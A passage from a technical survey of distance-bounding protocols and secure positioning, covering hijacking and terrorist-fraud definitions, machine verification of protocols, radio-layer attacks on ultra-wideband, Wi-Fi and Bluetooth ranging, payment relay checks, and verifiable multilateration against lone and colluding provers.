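The commitment doesn't prevent this because the attacker never needs to change it. Jamming may also be unnecessary. If the employee is logging in to a different verifier, the mainframe's receiver may discard the employee's final message because it is addressed elsewhere.

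Defences against terrorist fraud don't help, because they work only if the prover wants to keep its key secret. The attacker in the van has no reason to protect a stolen key, and the employee's terminal would ignore it anyway.

Cremers and colleagues examined 19 protocols and found hijacking attacks on ten, mostly relatives of Brands and Chaum's protocol. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and its relatives were not vulnerable because each prover's timed replies depend on its own key, so one prover's replies are wrong for any other. That protection can fail if honest devices nearby run another distance-bounding protocol whose replies the attacker can use.

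The obvious repairs, XORing the prover's identity into its replies and encrypting the untimed messages, both fail. If the attacker's identity differs from the employee's in only three bits, XORing leaves all but three of the employee's reply bits correct for the attacker. The attacker guesses those three and transmits them over the employee's signal at higher power, succeeding one time in eight. If the untimed messages are encrypted, the attacker can pose as a verifier to the employee and as a prover to the mainframe, passing the commitment from one encrypted channel to the other. The employee still answers the mainframe's timed challenges, which travel outside both channels.

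To repair the protocol, the prover can combine each challenge with a hash of its identity and a secret nonce it has committed to. The hash for the attacker's name is unrelated to the hash for the employee's, so the mainframe detects the mismatch in the replies. Alternatively, the prover can include its identity in the commitment. The attacker cannot make a matching commitment under another name because the employee's nonce stays secret until the timed phase ends. Neither repair requires an extra message or cryptographic operation.

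### Defining security

Before 2012, a designer could reasonably call a protocol secure if it resisted distance, mafia and terrorist fraud. Hijacking showed that resisting a list of known attacks was not enough, and even that was difficult. Brelurut and colleagues surveyed 42 protocols and found only nine that resisted every fraud they considered, which did not include hijacking.

In 2013, Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay proposed broader definitions, which Brelurut and colleagues set out in full. Let *B* be the greatest distance the verifier allows. A protocol is *α-resistant to distance fraud* if a dishonest prover beyond *B* makes the verifier accept with probability at most α, even when honest provers with other keys are close to the verifier. Because it allows for these honest provers, the definition also covers hijacking.

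A protocol is *β-resistant to man-in-the-middle attacks* if an outsider succeeds with probability at most β after a learning phase in which they can interact with honest provers and verifiers at any distance. During the attack, every prover with the targeted key must be beyond the distance bound *B*. Mafia fraud is the special case with one distant prover and no learning phase.

Collusion is harder to define because no protocol can prevent a prover from giving away its key. The definition therefore concerns what the accomplice can do afterwards. A protocol is *(γ, γ′)-resistant to collusion fraud* if, whenever a distant prover and an accomplice succeed with probability at least γ, they make possible a later man-in-the-middle attack that succeeds with probability at least γ′. A high γ′ means that helping once exposes the prover nearly as much as giving the key away. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol,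 an accomplice with the prover's help always succeeds, but later has no better chance than any other outsider. The protocol therefore meets the definition only with a γ′ too small to deter anyone.

Researchers disagree about how much the accomplice should gain. *Terrorism in Distance Bounding* (Fischlin and Onete, 2013) contrasts a very strong definition, proposed by Dürholz and others in 2011, with a weaker one. The strong definition requires that an accomplice who has been helped once can later do at least as well alone, while the weaker one requires only that the help improve the accomplice's later chances. Fischlin and Onete built a protocol with a deliberate back door so that an accomplice could use what it had learned. In *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* (2013), Vaudenay compared their approach with the one he developed with Boureanu and Mitrokotsa. He also objected that terrorist-fraud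 resistance is hard to falsify. To refute a claim of resistance, a critic has to show that no profitable later attack exists, which is much harder than demonstrating an attack.

Protection against collusion also takes many more rounds. Boureanu and Vaudenay calculated how many rounds are needed for SKI, the protocol family that accompanied the 2013 definitions, assuming that noise spoils 5% of rounds and the verifier rejects 1% of honest provers. Keeping an attack's chance of success near one in a million takes 91 rounds against an outsider, 151 against a lone dishonest prover and 315 against a prover with an accomplice.

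### Checking protocols by machine

Hand-written proofs are slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers have turned to software that checks every possible order of messages. These tools usually treat cryptography as unbreakable and do not model distance. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols: Verification without Time and Location*, Mauw, Smith and colleagues (2018) showed how to verify the protocols without modelling distance. If a prover can answer before the challenge reaches it, it could also have answered before the verifier sent the challenge. An incorrect distance therefore corresponds to an incorrect order of events, which an ordinary tool can detect. They proved this equivalence for a broad class of protocols.

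They then used the Tamarin prover to check 13 protocols and their variants, which took under six seconds each on average. Five protocols had flaws, two of them previously unknown. In PaySafe, a contactless payment protocol, the card's timed reply didn't depend on the reader's challenge, so a dishonest card could send the reply early.

The other protocol newly found vulnerable was TREAD, which Avoine, Bultel and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Terrorist-Fraud Resistant and Extractor-Free Anonymous Distance-Bounding Protocol*. As in SPADE, the prover encrypts signed secrets and sends them to the verifier. An attacker who poses as a verifier can persuade a distant honest prover to send them, decrypt them, encrypt them again for the real verifier and answer every timed challenge from close to that verifier. TREAD's security proof assumed that honest provers never deal with dishonest verifiers.

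That work left out terrorist fraud. Toro Pozo (2019), in *Computational and symbolic analysis of distance-bounding protocols*, extended the approach to collusion and to more than 25 protocols. The question he and his colleagues asked was whether a false proof of proximity is still possible after the collusion has ended. Debant, Delaune and Wiedling (2022), in *So near and yet so far – Symbolic verification of distance-bounding protocols*, automated more of the analysis with another tool, ProVerif. They proved that it is enough to consider arrangements of at most four participants. For most protocols they could also identify a best strategy for the colluding prover, one that gives away no more than any other. Counting variants separately, they analysed 27 protocols:

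| Attack | Proved secure | Attack found | Outside the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance hijacking | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Terrorist fraud | 12 | 13 | 2 |

Only five of the 27 passed all three tests, and one of those was a toy example. The three that failed the mafia-fraud test were the original SPADE and two versions of TREAD. Including the verifier's identity in the prover's signature fixes that flaw, but they remain open to hijacking. Three payment protocols, including Mastercard's, resisted mafia fraud but neither of the other attacks. Debant and colleagues suggest that terrorist fraud might be useful in a payment card, since it would let the owner authorise a single purchase by someone else.

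"Proved secure" has a narrow meaning here. The software replaces the many one-bit rounds with a single exchange of long messages, so it cannot measure an attacker's chance of guessing correctly or distinguish between Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the tree protocol and Poulidor. It also does not model an accomplice who receives partly altered answers. The original Swiss-knife protocol passed the terrorist-fraud test, yet Boureanu and Vaudenay list exactly that attack against it. Small modelling choices can also change the result. An earlier analysis, for example, had declared Hancke and Kuhn's protocol resistant to terrorist fraud.

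Protocols that use quantum signals are at an earlier stage. In *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026), Bogner, Abidin and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal formally proven secure against distance, mafia and terrorist fraud, and set out a framework for such proofs. *Security evaluation of quantum distance-bounding protocols via semidefinite programming* (2026) applies numerical optimisation to these protocols.

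### A prover that gives its key away

All the defences against terrorist fraud assume that rational provers want to protect their long-term credentials even from their accomplices, as Avoine, Bultel and colleagues put it. This is plausible for a bank card, because an accomplice who had the key could go on spending. It is much less plausible if the key is stolen, if the prover can cancel it the next day, or if the same person owns both devices.

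In those cases the prover can copy the key to a device near the verifier, which then runs the protocol honestly. More rounds or a tighter time limit do not prevent this. The distance bound is even correct under the definition that Cremers and colleagues use, because the key is within the stated distance. The verifier can learn where a particular device is only if the hardware provides some assurance that the key cannot leave that device.

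## Processing delay and attacks on the radio signal

Even if a key cannot leave its device, the distance bound is only as reliable as the verifier's estimate of how quickly the device can answer. Proofs for distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by assuming that the prover computes almost instantly.

In practice the verifier has to allow some processing time *p*, and a cheat who needs none can be up to *vp*/2 beyond the distance bound. For radio, this extra distance is 15 cm for an allowance of 1 nanosecond, 150 m for 1 microsecond, and 150 km for 1 millisecond.

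### A prover that answers before it understands

Signatures are much too slow for the timed phase, so protocol designers chose XOR and table lookups. But these operations account for only a small part of the delay. Before a prover can XOR a challenge bit, its radio has to detect the signal, convert it to digital form and decide whether it represents 0 or 1. It then has to reverse the process to reply. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* (2010), Rasmussen and Čapkun put the delay from these steps at about 170 nanoseconds, enough for a cheat to make the prover appear 25 m closer.

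They built a prover that sends the challenge back without first working out what it says:

1. The prover picks a string of secret bits and sends the verifier a signed commitment to them.
2. The verifier transmits its challenge as a continuous signal on one radio channel.
3. The prover shifts the incoming signal to a higher or lower channel and retransmits it at once, using only analogue components. Its choice of channel conveys its current secret bit.
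4. An ordinary radio in the prover decodes the challenge at its own pace. The prover then signs the challenge, its secret bits and the verifier's identity.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the commitment, and confirms that the returned signal matches the one it sent.

The prototype's delay averaged 0.91 nanoseconds over ten measurements, so a dishonest prover with instantaneous hardware could appear about 14 cm closer than it is. The prototype did not include the switch between the two reply channels, which Rasmussen and Čapkun expected to add very little delay.

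Because the prover reflects every signal it receives, an attacker can send it a faint signal, see which channel it comes back on, and learn the current secret bit. The verifier therefore requires every secret bit to last equally long. An attacker who replies early with the first bit has to stretch it until the prover moves on to the second, and the verifier detects that the first bit lasts too long.

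### Trusting the prover's stopwatch

Commercial radios are far slower. The ultra-wideband radio used in *UWB-based Secure Ranging and Localization* (Tippenhauer and Capkun, 2012) took about 75 microseconds to process a message, which could let a dishonest prover appear 11 km closer than it is. The paper uses the radio for *authenticated ranging*, in which the verifier trusts the prover to follow the protocol and subtracts the prover's processing time, either a known constant or a figure that the prover reports.

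The radio couldn't carry a challenge in its timed messages, so the prover changed its radio address every round, following a secret sequence that it shared with the verifier. On average, the verifier called the correct address in half the rounds and a random one in the rest. An outsider that answered without knowing the sequence had an even chance of exposing itself in each round.

A long processing delay doesn't help an outside attacker if the prover is honest and the verifier knows how long the delay was. But a dishonest prover without fast hardware can appear 15 m closer by overstating its delay by 100 nanoseconds.

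The standard ranging systems for ultra-wideband, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth all depend on the devices being honest. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes this of both devices, because a device that reports its own timestamps can easily falsify them. These systems can protect a car owner from thieves, but they cannot prove where a device is if its owner wants to mislead the verifier.

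### Reading early and committing late

Protocol proofs also treat a bit as arriving instantly, but a radio sends it as a *symbol*, a stretch of waveform with some duration. In Bluetooth's basic mode, each symbol lasts 1 microsecond, long enough for light to travel 300 m. An ordinary receiver uses the whole symbol to average out noise, but an attacker with a clearer signal may recognise the symbol from its first part. The attacker can also begin transmitting a symbol before knowing its value, then send the rest strongly enough for the receiver to decode the symbol correctly.

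Suppose a genuine reply reaches the verifier at time zero, and a nearby attacker can recognise its value 300 nanoseconds later. The attacker starts sending an ambiguous symbol 200 nanoseconds before time zero and gives it the right value halfway through. The verifier decodes the correct bit but records its arrival 200 nanoseconds early, which shortens the measured distance by 30 m. The attacker does not guess any bits or break any cryptography, so adding rounds would not help.

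*Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (Anliker, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) describes how current standards deal with attackers who recognise a symbol before it ends. Ultra-wideband uses pulses lasting only nanoseconds, so an attacker gains little by recognising one early. Secure Wi-Fi ranging keeps long symbols but makes their shape unpredictable, so an attacker can't infer the rest of a symbol from its beginning. Bluetooth relies on the receiver to detect signs of tampering.

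### Why enlargement is harder to rule out

An attacker can enlarge a measured distance just by repeating a signal it has already received, whereas shortening the distance requires producing a signal before the information in it is available. Unpredictable challenges and secret keys don't prevent enlargement, because a delayed copy contains all the right bits. A dishonest prover can enlarge the distance even more easily, by waiting before it replies.

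An outsider who wants two honest devices to appear farther apart also has to hide the original signal by jamming it or drowning it out, which may leave traces. Singh's *Secure Distance Estimation* describes a method for 5G in which the receiver checks both the data and the evenness of the received power. Parts of the signal sent at equal power should arrive at nearly equal power, and interference tends to cause errors in the data or make the power vary more.

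A signal from an honest device can arrive late if a wall weakens the direct path, because the strongest signal the receiver gets may then be a reflection that has travelled farther. The receiver can search for a fainter signal that arrived earlier, but the more readily it accepts one, the easier it is for an attacker to insert a false one and shorten the measured distance.

The ultra-wideband industry has concentrated on attacks that shorten the measured distance. *UWB Secure Ranging* (Mandyam, Luo and Perraud, 2022), written for the FiRa Consortium, an industry body, defines secure ranging as measurement with protection against "distance shortening" attacks. That focus is sensible for a lock, because an attack that lengthens the distance only keeps the owner out.

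### Contactless payment

Mastercard's specifications have included a relay check since 2016. The reader sends the card a random number, times the reply and compares the time with limits that the card supplies. If three attempts take too long, the reader rejects the payment. The check runs only if both the card and the reader support it (Mehr Nezhad, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022, *Practical EMV relay protection*) knew of no commercial card or reader that used it. In a review of attacks on card payments, Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025, *SoK*) wrote that the check still seemed to be unavailable, but they cited the 2022 paper as their evidence.

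Radu and colleagues tested a card that did support it. Its response time varied so much with its distance from the reader that a relayed card in the best position could pass as a genuine one in a poor position. Visa had proposed a different defence, which links the payment to an identifier from the initial radio exchange but doesn't time anything. The researchers bypassed it with a modified phone. They also used a relay to take payments from a locked iPhone that had a Visa card set up for public transport, testing amounts up to £1,000.

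They proposed moving the timed exchange to a lower layer of the card's communication system, where replies need less processing and take a more consistent time. *PURE* (Coppola, Camurati and colleagues, 2024) went further and used the ultra-wideband radios in recent phones. It compared how long a relay could be before each system detected it. The last column assumes that the attacker forwards the raw radio signal with negligible delay, whereas ordinary relay equipment loses time decoding messages.

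| System | Timing uncertainty | Undetected relay, ordinary equipment | Undetected relay, raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's check | Milliseconds | Kilometres | About 100 km |
| Radu and colleagues' protocol | Microseconds | None | Kilometres |
| PURE | Nanoseconds | None | 50 cm |

Debant and colleagues proved that Mastercard's protocol resists mafia fraud, but their model omits the variation in timing that a real reader has to tolerate. PURE avoids most of this variation by measuring the distance over ultra-wideband while the payment continues over the usual contactless link. This adds 41 milliseconds to a payment that takes about 630. Because PURE needs an ultra-wideband radio at both ends, it works for phones and watches but not for ordinary plastic cards.

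### Car keys and ultra-wideband

Older keyless cars unlock when they can communicate with the key, assuming that its radio has a short range. Singh cites a demonstration in which researchers used a relay to open a car and drive it away while the key was several hundred metres away. Newer systems measure the distance with ultra-wideband radio and might unlock the door only when the owner's phone is within 5 m.

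Under the IEEE 802.15.4z standard, each device sends a long train of pulses whose polarities depend on a shared secret key, whereas Brands and Chaum proposed exchanging single bits. The receiver compares the whole train with the one it expects and looks for the earliest match. In the widely used high-rate mode, the pulses are less than 16 nanoseconds apart, so echoes of one pulse overlap with the next. The low-rate mode leaves more than 250 nanoseconds between pulses, which avoids the overlap and allows simpler defences.

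The overlap makes it hard for a high-rate receiver to distinguish a weak direct signal from interference. *Ghost Peak* (2021) presents the first practical over-the-air attack on this mode, demonstrated on chips from Apple, NXP and Qorvo. Without knowing the key, the attacker transmits interference that sometimes looks like an early arrival. With $65 of equipment, the attack made devices 12 m apart appear to be touching in up to 4% of attempts. Designers of gate access systems typically aim for about one false acceptance in a million. At 4% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of getting in within 17 tries.

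Later work suggests that the fault lies in the receivers rather than the standard. In *Ghost Peak* and earlier studies, the receiver accepted any early peak above a threshold. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues at Apple, 2023) describes a stronger attack on that design, which places the false peak at a chosen time. The paper also presents a different receiver and proves that its chance of accepting an arrival that is too early stays below a set limit, assuming that the pulse polarities are random and both devices are trustworthy.

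A proof for one receiver is weak evidence that a chip with a secret design is secure. *FAST* (2024) introduced a way to estimate very small attack success rates from a practical number of tests, and applied it to a Qorvo chip. The estimated rate ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2^128, depending on the chip's settings and the attack. A well-designed attack signal could also bypass the chip's additional consistency checks. Because the path between a phone and a payment terminal is short and clear, Coppola and colleagues can use stricter settings. They calculate that the *Ghost Peak* attack would succeed against PURE once in 2^48 attempts.

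### Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

The 2023 Wi-Fi standard IEEE 802.11az replaces the publicly known ranging signal of earlier versions with one generated from a secret key. Antonijević and colleagues found few products that support it. A Google Pixel 9a showed no secure ranging features in their tests, and a development board advertised as fully compliant authenticated its messages but still sent the predictable signal.

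They also found that the protection depends heavily on how the network is set up. On a home or office network using the older WPA2 security, anyone who knows the shared password and records a device joining can work out its keys and generate valid ranging signals. WPA3 prevents that, but someone with the password can still set up a false access point. Devices may also fall back to insecure ranging without the user noticing. If an administrator forbids this fallback, an attacker can easily block ranging.

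Bluetooth Channel Sounding, introduced in Bluetooth 6.0, combines round-trip timing with measurements of the phase of radio waves at several frequencies. According to *Channel Modeling for Phase-Based Ranging* (2026), it can measure distances to within a metre. Its timing signals occupy only 1 or 2 MHz, compared with about 500 MHz for ultra-wideband, so they change slowly. Anliker and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this slow change without reading any symbols.

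If *x*(*t*) is a slowly changing signal and *x*′(*t*) is its slope, its value a short time Δ later is approximately

*x*(*t* + Δ) ≈ *x*(*t*) + Δ · *x*′(*t*).

A filter that adds a small multiple of a signal's slope to the signal itself therefore makes the signal appear to arrive earlier. The receiver times the arrival by the waveform's shape, which the filter has shifted earlier, even though no information travels faster than light.

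In simulations with 100 packets for each of four configurations, the filter reduced the measured distance by 17 to 19 m on average. A bench prototype reduced it by about 20 m with the 1 MHz signals. These figures come from multiplying the time shift by 30 cm per nanosecond, which is correct if the attacker filters the messages in both directions. Filtering only one direction would halve the reduction.

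The Bluetooth specification suggests three measures for detecting attacks, and Anliker and colleagues tested all of them. The filtered signals looked so much like ordinary noisy ones that any threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject many honest devices. The researchers did not attack commercial chips over the air. They used a software model of a receiver and assumed that an attacker could keep up with Bluetooth's rapid channel changes, which they describe as an engineering challenge.

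The industry group behind Bluetooth had disclosed a separate attack in November 2025 that distorts the receiver's timing by periodically amplifying the signal. The group added one of the three detection measures in response, and Anliker and colleagues consider that measure effective against amplification. Combining timing with phase measurement doesn't reliably stop their own attack, because the phase method also uses narrow signals and earlier researchers had found ways to shorten the distances it measures. Sharper symbol transitions or wider channels would help, but both would use the radio spectrum less efficiently.

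## Verifiable multilateration: from distances to a position

Multilateration is the usual way to compute a position from several distances, by finding the point that fits them all. A dishonest prover can lengthen each distance separately. Čapkun and Hubaux (2005), in *Secure positioning of wireless devices with application to sensor networks*, showed that the verifiers can still trust the computed position if it lies inside the triangle they form. Čapkun and Hubaux called the method *verifiable multilateration* and analysed it further in *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (2006).

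### The algorithm

On a flat surface, the method needs at least three verifiers. They report to a central authority that trusts them and knows exactly where they are.

1. Each verifier *i*, at position (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), runs a distance-bounding protocol with the prover and sends the authority its distance bound *b*ᵢ.
2. The authority finds the point (*x*, *y*) that fits the bounds best, which is the one that minimises Σ (*b*ᵢ − √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)²))².
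3. It checks that every bound is within a set error, δ, of the distance from that verifier to the computed point.
4. It checks that the point lies inside at least one triangle with verifiers at its corners.

Each verifier times its own round trip, so the verifiers' clocks don't have to agree. For the triangle test, the authority goes round the three edges in order. For the edge from verifier *i* to verifier *j* it calculates

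(*y* − *y*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) − (*x* − *x*ᵢ)(*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ),

which is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. If all three results have the same sign, the point is inside.

Čapkun and Hubaux accept a position that passes both tests and reject any other. Monga and Sicari (2009), in *On the Impact of Localization Data in Wireless Sensor Networks*, call a position "robust" if it passes both tests, "malicious" if it fails the δ-test, and "unknown" if it passes the δ-test but lies outside every triangle. "Malicious" is a strong word for failing the δ-test, because a reflection off a wall can also lengthen a measured distance.

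### Why a lone cheat cannot fake a point in the triangle

Suppose the prover is at *p* and wants the authority to compute a different point, *q*, inside the verifiers' triangle. The perpendicular bisector of the segment from *p* to *q* separates the points nearer to *q* from those nearer to *p*. If no verifier were on *q*'s side, all three corners, and therefore the whole triangle, would lie on *p*'s side or on the bisector, which is impossible because *q* is in the triangle. At least one verifier must therefore be nearer to *q* than to *p*, and to appear at *q* the prover would have to shorten its measured distance to that verifier, which distance bounding prevents.

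The proof works wherever *p* is, so a prover outside the triangle can't pretend to be inside it either. It also covers an external attacker who delays an honest prover's signals, since delay only lengthens the measured distances. Čapkun and Hubaux reach the result differently, by drawing a circle around each verifier through *p* and observing that the three circles together cover the triangle.

In three dimensions, the line becomes a plane, and the three verifiers become four, placed at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Four verifiers on level ground enclose no volume, so at least one must be higher than the devices it helps to locate.

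In this example, the verifiers are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), with distances in kilometres. The table shows how a prover would have to change its reply times to claim each of two false positions, one inside the triangle and one outside.

| Verifier | Distance from (2, 3) | Distance from (4, 4) | Change in reply | Distance from (8, 8) | Distance from (12, 12) | Change in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
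| (0, 0) | 3.61 | 5.66 | 13.7 μs later | 11.31 | 16.97 | 37.7 μs later |
| (10, 0) | 8.54 | 7.21 | 8.9 μs earlier | 8.25 | 12.17 | 26.1 μs later |
| (0, 10) | 7.28 | 7.21 | 0.5 μs earlier | 8.25 | 12.17 | 26.1 μs later |

A prover at (2, 3) that wants to appear at (4, 4) can lengthen its measured distance to the first verifier by delaying its reply. But it would also have to shorten its measured distance to the second from 8.54 to 7.21 km, which means replying before the challenge arrives. If it lengthens only the first distance, the best-fitting point is about (3.27, 4.23). The three bounds then differ from the verifiers' distances to that point by roughly 310, 600 and 650 metres, and the δ-test fails.

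With only three verifiers, the authority can tell that a distance has been lengthened, but not always which one. If more verifiers are in range, it can compute the position separately in each triangle of verifiers and discard the distances that don't fit.

### Outside the triangle

A prover at (8, 8) can appear to be at (12, 12) only by delaying its replies. The false distances agree perfectly, so they pass the δ-test. An honest prover at (12, 12) would produce the same measurements. The triangle test stops the authority from accepting the false position, but it would also reject the honest prover.

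The prover at (2, 3) could also claim to be at (12, 12), since that point is farther from all three verifiers. Shmatikov and Wang (2007), in *Secure Verification of Location Claims with Simultaneous Distance Modification*, point out that a device could eavesdrop from the middle of a wireless network while claiming to be far away. An "unknown" verdict is therefore not evidence that a device is outside the triangle.

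In *Security Games for Node Localization through Verifiable Multilateration*, Basilico, Gatti and colleagues (2014) calculated how much this matters when the verifiers have a limited radio range *R*. They found that the best layout for three verifiers is an equilateral triangle with sides of length *R*. The triangle covers only 61% of the area that all three can reach, which has the same corners but bulging sides.

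If the authority accepted positions in the other 39%, a prover could mislead it by up to (2 − √3)*R*, about 0.27*R*. In the worst case, the prover is just inside an edge and claims to be at its mirror image on the other side. Both points are equally far from the verifiers at the two ends of that edge, so the prover only has to delay its reply to the third. With a range of 250 m, the error is 67 m. The radio range limits the error, because a claimed position farther away would be out of range. If the verifiers can communicate at any distance, the error has no such limit.

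One remedy is to put verifiers on or beyond the border of the area that matters. Mumtaz and Singh (2025), in *TRICK*, consider doing this with satellites in low Earth orbit. Global coverage would take a very large fleet, because a receiver would need two-way contact with at least three satellites at once. They instead propose two exchanges with a single moving satellite, combined with ordinary broadcasts from navigation satellites such as Galileo's.

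A one-way broadcast gives a distance only if the receiver's clock is right. Suppose the receiver sets its clock by the two-way exchange, and an attacker delays the satellite's reply by 1 millisecond. The clock is then wrong by half a millisecond, and every navigation satellite appears 150 km too close. The attacker has used a delay to shorten the measured distances, and can now lengthen each one to suit a false position. In a simulation, Mumtaz and Singh used this attack to make a receiver in Paris compute a position in Zurich.

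TRICK measures the sum of two distances, from the receiver to the low satellite and from a navigation satellite to the receiver. The clock error cancels out, and delaying a signal can only increase the sum. In a repeat of the Zurich attack, the receiver computed a point inside the permitted region, but the measured sums disagreed with that point by more than the 50 m tolerance, which exposed the attack. The receiver performs these checks itself, so TRICK protects an honest user but doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the device's owner.

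### Choosing the tolerance

Real measurements never fit one point exactly, so the authority has to allow some error, δ. Čapkun and Hubaux set δ at 3σ, where σ is the expected standard deviation of the computed position. They estimated σ from published tests of an ultra-wideband system over distances up to 50 m. In a triangle of three base stations, σ was below 0.5 m in the middle and rose to 1 m near the stations, which suggests a δ between 1.5 and 3 m.

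The authority has to choose a single value of the tolerance δ in advance. If it adjusted δ to the computed position, a cheat could alter the distances to get a larger tolerance. If δ is small, the authority rejects some honest provers. For example, if noise gives the error in a bound a standard deviation of 1 m, the authority rejects a correct bound about 13% of the time when δ is 1.5 m and about 0.3% of the time when δ is 3 m.

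A larger δ lets a dishonest prover move its computed position farther. The move can exceed δ, although Čapkun and Hubaux conclude that δ is the maximum. The tolerance applies to each distance separately, and a prover can move its apparent position farther than any one distance shrinks. At the centre of an equilateral triangle, a move of 2 m towards the middle of an edge shortens the distances to the two ends of that edge by only about 1 m each. With a δ of 3 m, the prover can therefore move its apparent position by about 6 m.

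A prover can gain more near an edge. Suppose two verifiers are 50 m apart and the prover is 12 m inside the midpoint of the edge between them. The prover is 27.7 m from each verifier, less than 3 m farther than the midpoint is, so it can answer those two promptly, delay its reply to the third, and appear to be almost on the edge. If *a* is half the length of the edge and δ is the distance by which the prover can shorten a measurement, the possible gain is about √((*a* + δ)² − *a*²). In this example, halving δ from 3 m to 1.5 m only reduces the gain from 12.6 m to 8.8 m. For verifiers 10 km apart, a δ of 3 m allows a gain of about 170 m. An authority should therefore keep its triangles' edges well away from places where it needs reliable positions.

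Adding verifiers makes cheating harder because a false position has to fit more distances. Monga and Sicari simulated a device at the centre of a field 100 m square, with a timing error of 2 nanoseconds. With a verifier at each corner and a δ of 1 m or less, a cheating device that passed the tests had shifted its apparent position by less than 1 m. The centre favours the verifiers, though, so this result doesn't extend to the edges.

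With three verifiers, the only sensible δ Monga and Sicari found was about 35 m, and even then the method classed roughly 90% of honest devices as unknown. A likely cause is the approximate search they used to find the best-fitting point, since they warn that the choice of search method is critical. Geometry can't explain such a poor result, because light travels only 60 cm in 2 nanoseconds and the device was well inside the triangle.

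### When the prover reports its own delay

Verifiable multilateration also works with authenticated ranging, but the guarantee is weaker because the verifier subtracts whatever processing time the prover reports. Authentication shows only that the prover sent this figure, not that it is true. The prover at (2, 3) can therefore appear at (4, 4) without replying early to anyone. It adds 8.9 microseconds to the processing time it reports to the second verifier and 0.5 microseconds to the time it reports to the third, and delays its reply to the first by 13.7 microseconds. All three distances fit the false position, which is inside the triangle, so it passes both tests.

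Čapkun and Hubaux therefore recommend this version only where the verifiers and provers trust each other and the threat comes from outsiders. Its advantage is that the prover doesn't have to respond within nanoseconds, though it must still measure time to the nanosecond.

The current ultra-wideband standard follows the same pattern. According to *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023), its simpler mode subtracts the responding device's reply time from the round-trip time, after correcting for differences in clock speed. In the other mode, each device times a round trip and the responder sends its measurements to the other device. The Apple and Samsung products examined in the paper use this second mode by default.

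### One reply for all the verifiers

A prover outside the triangle cheats by delaying its reply to each verifier by a different amount. To stop it from varying the delay, Shmatikov and Wang proposed a protocol in which one verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, the prover broadcasts a single reply, and all the verifiers record when it arrives. If the prover waits before broadcasting, every measured distance grows by the same amount, *k*. Shmatikov and Wang call this *simultaneous distance modification*.

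To get from (8, 8) to (12, 12), the prover would have to add 5.66 km to one distance and 3.92 km to the other two, which a single broadcast can't do. In general, a prover at *p* can appear at *q* only if every verifier is the same distance *k* farther from *q* than from *p*, which means that all the verifiers must lie on one branch of a hyperbola with foci *p* and *q*.

Three verifiers sometimes accept a false position. In the example, a prover at (0.84, 0.84), close to the first verifier, can broadcast 61 microseconds late and appear at (−13.70, −13.70), about 20 km away. Each of the three verifiers is 18.2 km farther from the false position than from the true one. But a fourth verifier at (10, 10) would be 20.6 km farther, so its measurement would not match the false position.

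Shmatikov and Wang prove that four verifiers at the corners of a rectangle are enough wherever the prover is on the plane. This is because a path along three sides of a rectangle turns through 180 degrees, and one branch of a hyperbola always turns through less. They also allow for some dishonest verifiers by letting the verifiers vote on the position. In their simulations with randomly scattered verifiers, a slight honest majority was usually enough.

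All this depends on the prover sending the same signal to every verifier. A prover that has directional antennas and knows where the verifiers are can send each one a separate reply, making some distances look shorter, even inside the triangle. Suppose only one verifier sends a challenge, and the system uses that verifier's round trip to estimate when the prover replied. If the prover delays its reply to that verifier but answers the others promptly, the system's estimate of the reply time will be too late for the prompt replies, and it will underestimate those distances. Having each verifier send its own challenge and measure its own round trip prevents this. That method is safer against a well-equipped prover, although it can confirm positions only inside the triangle.

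### A single device that nobody has copied

Čapkun and Hubaux's guarantee covers an attacker who controls only the device whose position the verifiers are checking. If that device can't shorten a distance bound, and the verifiers are honest and know their own positions, a computed position that passes both tests is correct to within the measurement error and the tolerance δ allows.

The prover must also stay in one place while the verifiers measure their distances to it. Tippenhauer and Capkun found attacks that a moving prover can carry out. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 m in ten seconds, so verifiers that take turns have to finish quickly.

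Above all, the proof assumes that all the distances start from the same point *p*. If several devices hold the same key and each answers the verifier nearest to it, the distances start from different points. Basilico and colleagues call the method unsuitable when attackers collude in this way. Chiang, Haas and colleagues write in *Secure location verification using simultaneous multilateration* that most earlier studies of location verification ignored attackers who share their private keys. Čapkun and Hubaux suggested building the key into tamper-proof hardware or recognising each radio by small peculiarities in its signal, but noted that tamper-proofing has its limits.

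## Why colluding provers can fake any position

Čapkun and Hubaux described how an attacker with several devices can defeat verifiable multilateration. The attacker copies a device, including its key, and puts one copy beside each verifier. Each copy answers only the verifier next to it and delays its replies until the measured distance matches the false position. Delaying is enough because each copy is closer to its verifier than the false position is. Three people who share a key can do the same with their own devices.

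*Colluding provers* are several devices at different places that cooperate to look like one device somewhere else. In 2009 four cryptographers proved that no protocol can reliably detect them if position is the prover's only credential.

### Copies that need no link

The verifiers are again at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), with distances in kilometres, and the false position is (4, 4). A lone prover at (2, 3) could not claim that point, but an attacker can by placing three copies of the prover, each 100 m from a different verifier. The false position is 5.66 km from the first verifier and 7.21 km from the other two, so the first copy waits 37 microseconds before each reply and the others wait 47. The three distance bounds fit (4, 4) exactly and the point is inside the verifiers' triangle, so the authority accepts it.

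The copies don't have to communicate during the attack, because each verifier sends its own random challenges and the correct reply to one verifier doesn't depend on what the others sent. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, for instance, each copy can use the shared key to run a complete session with its own verifier. The attacker only has to give every copy the same false position beforehand.

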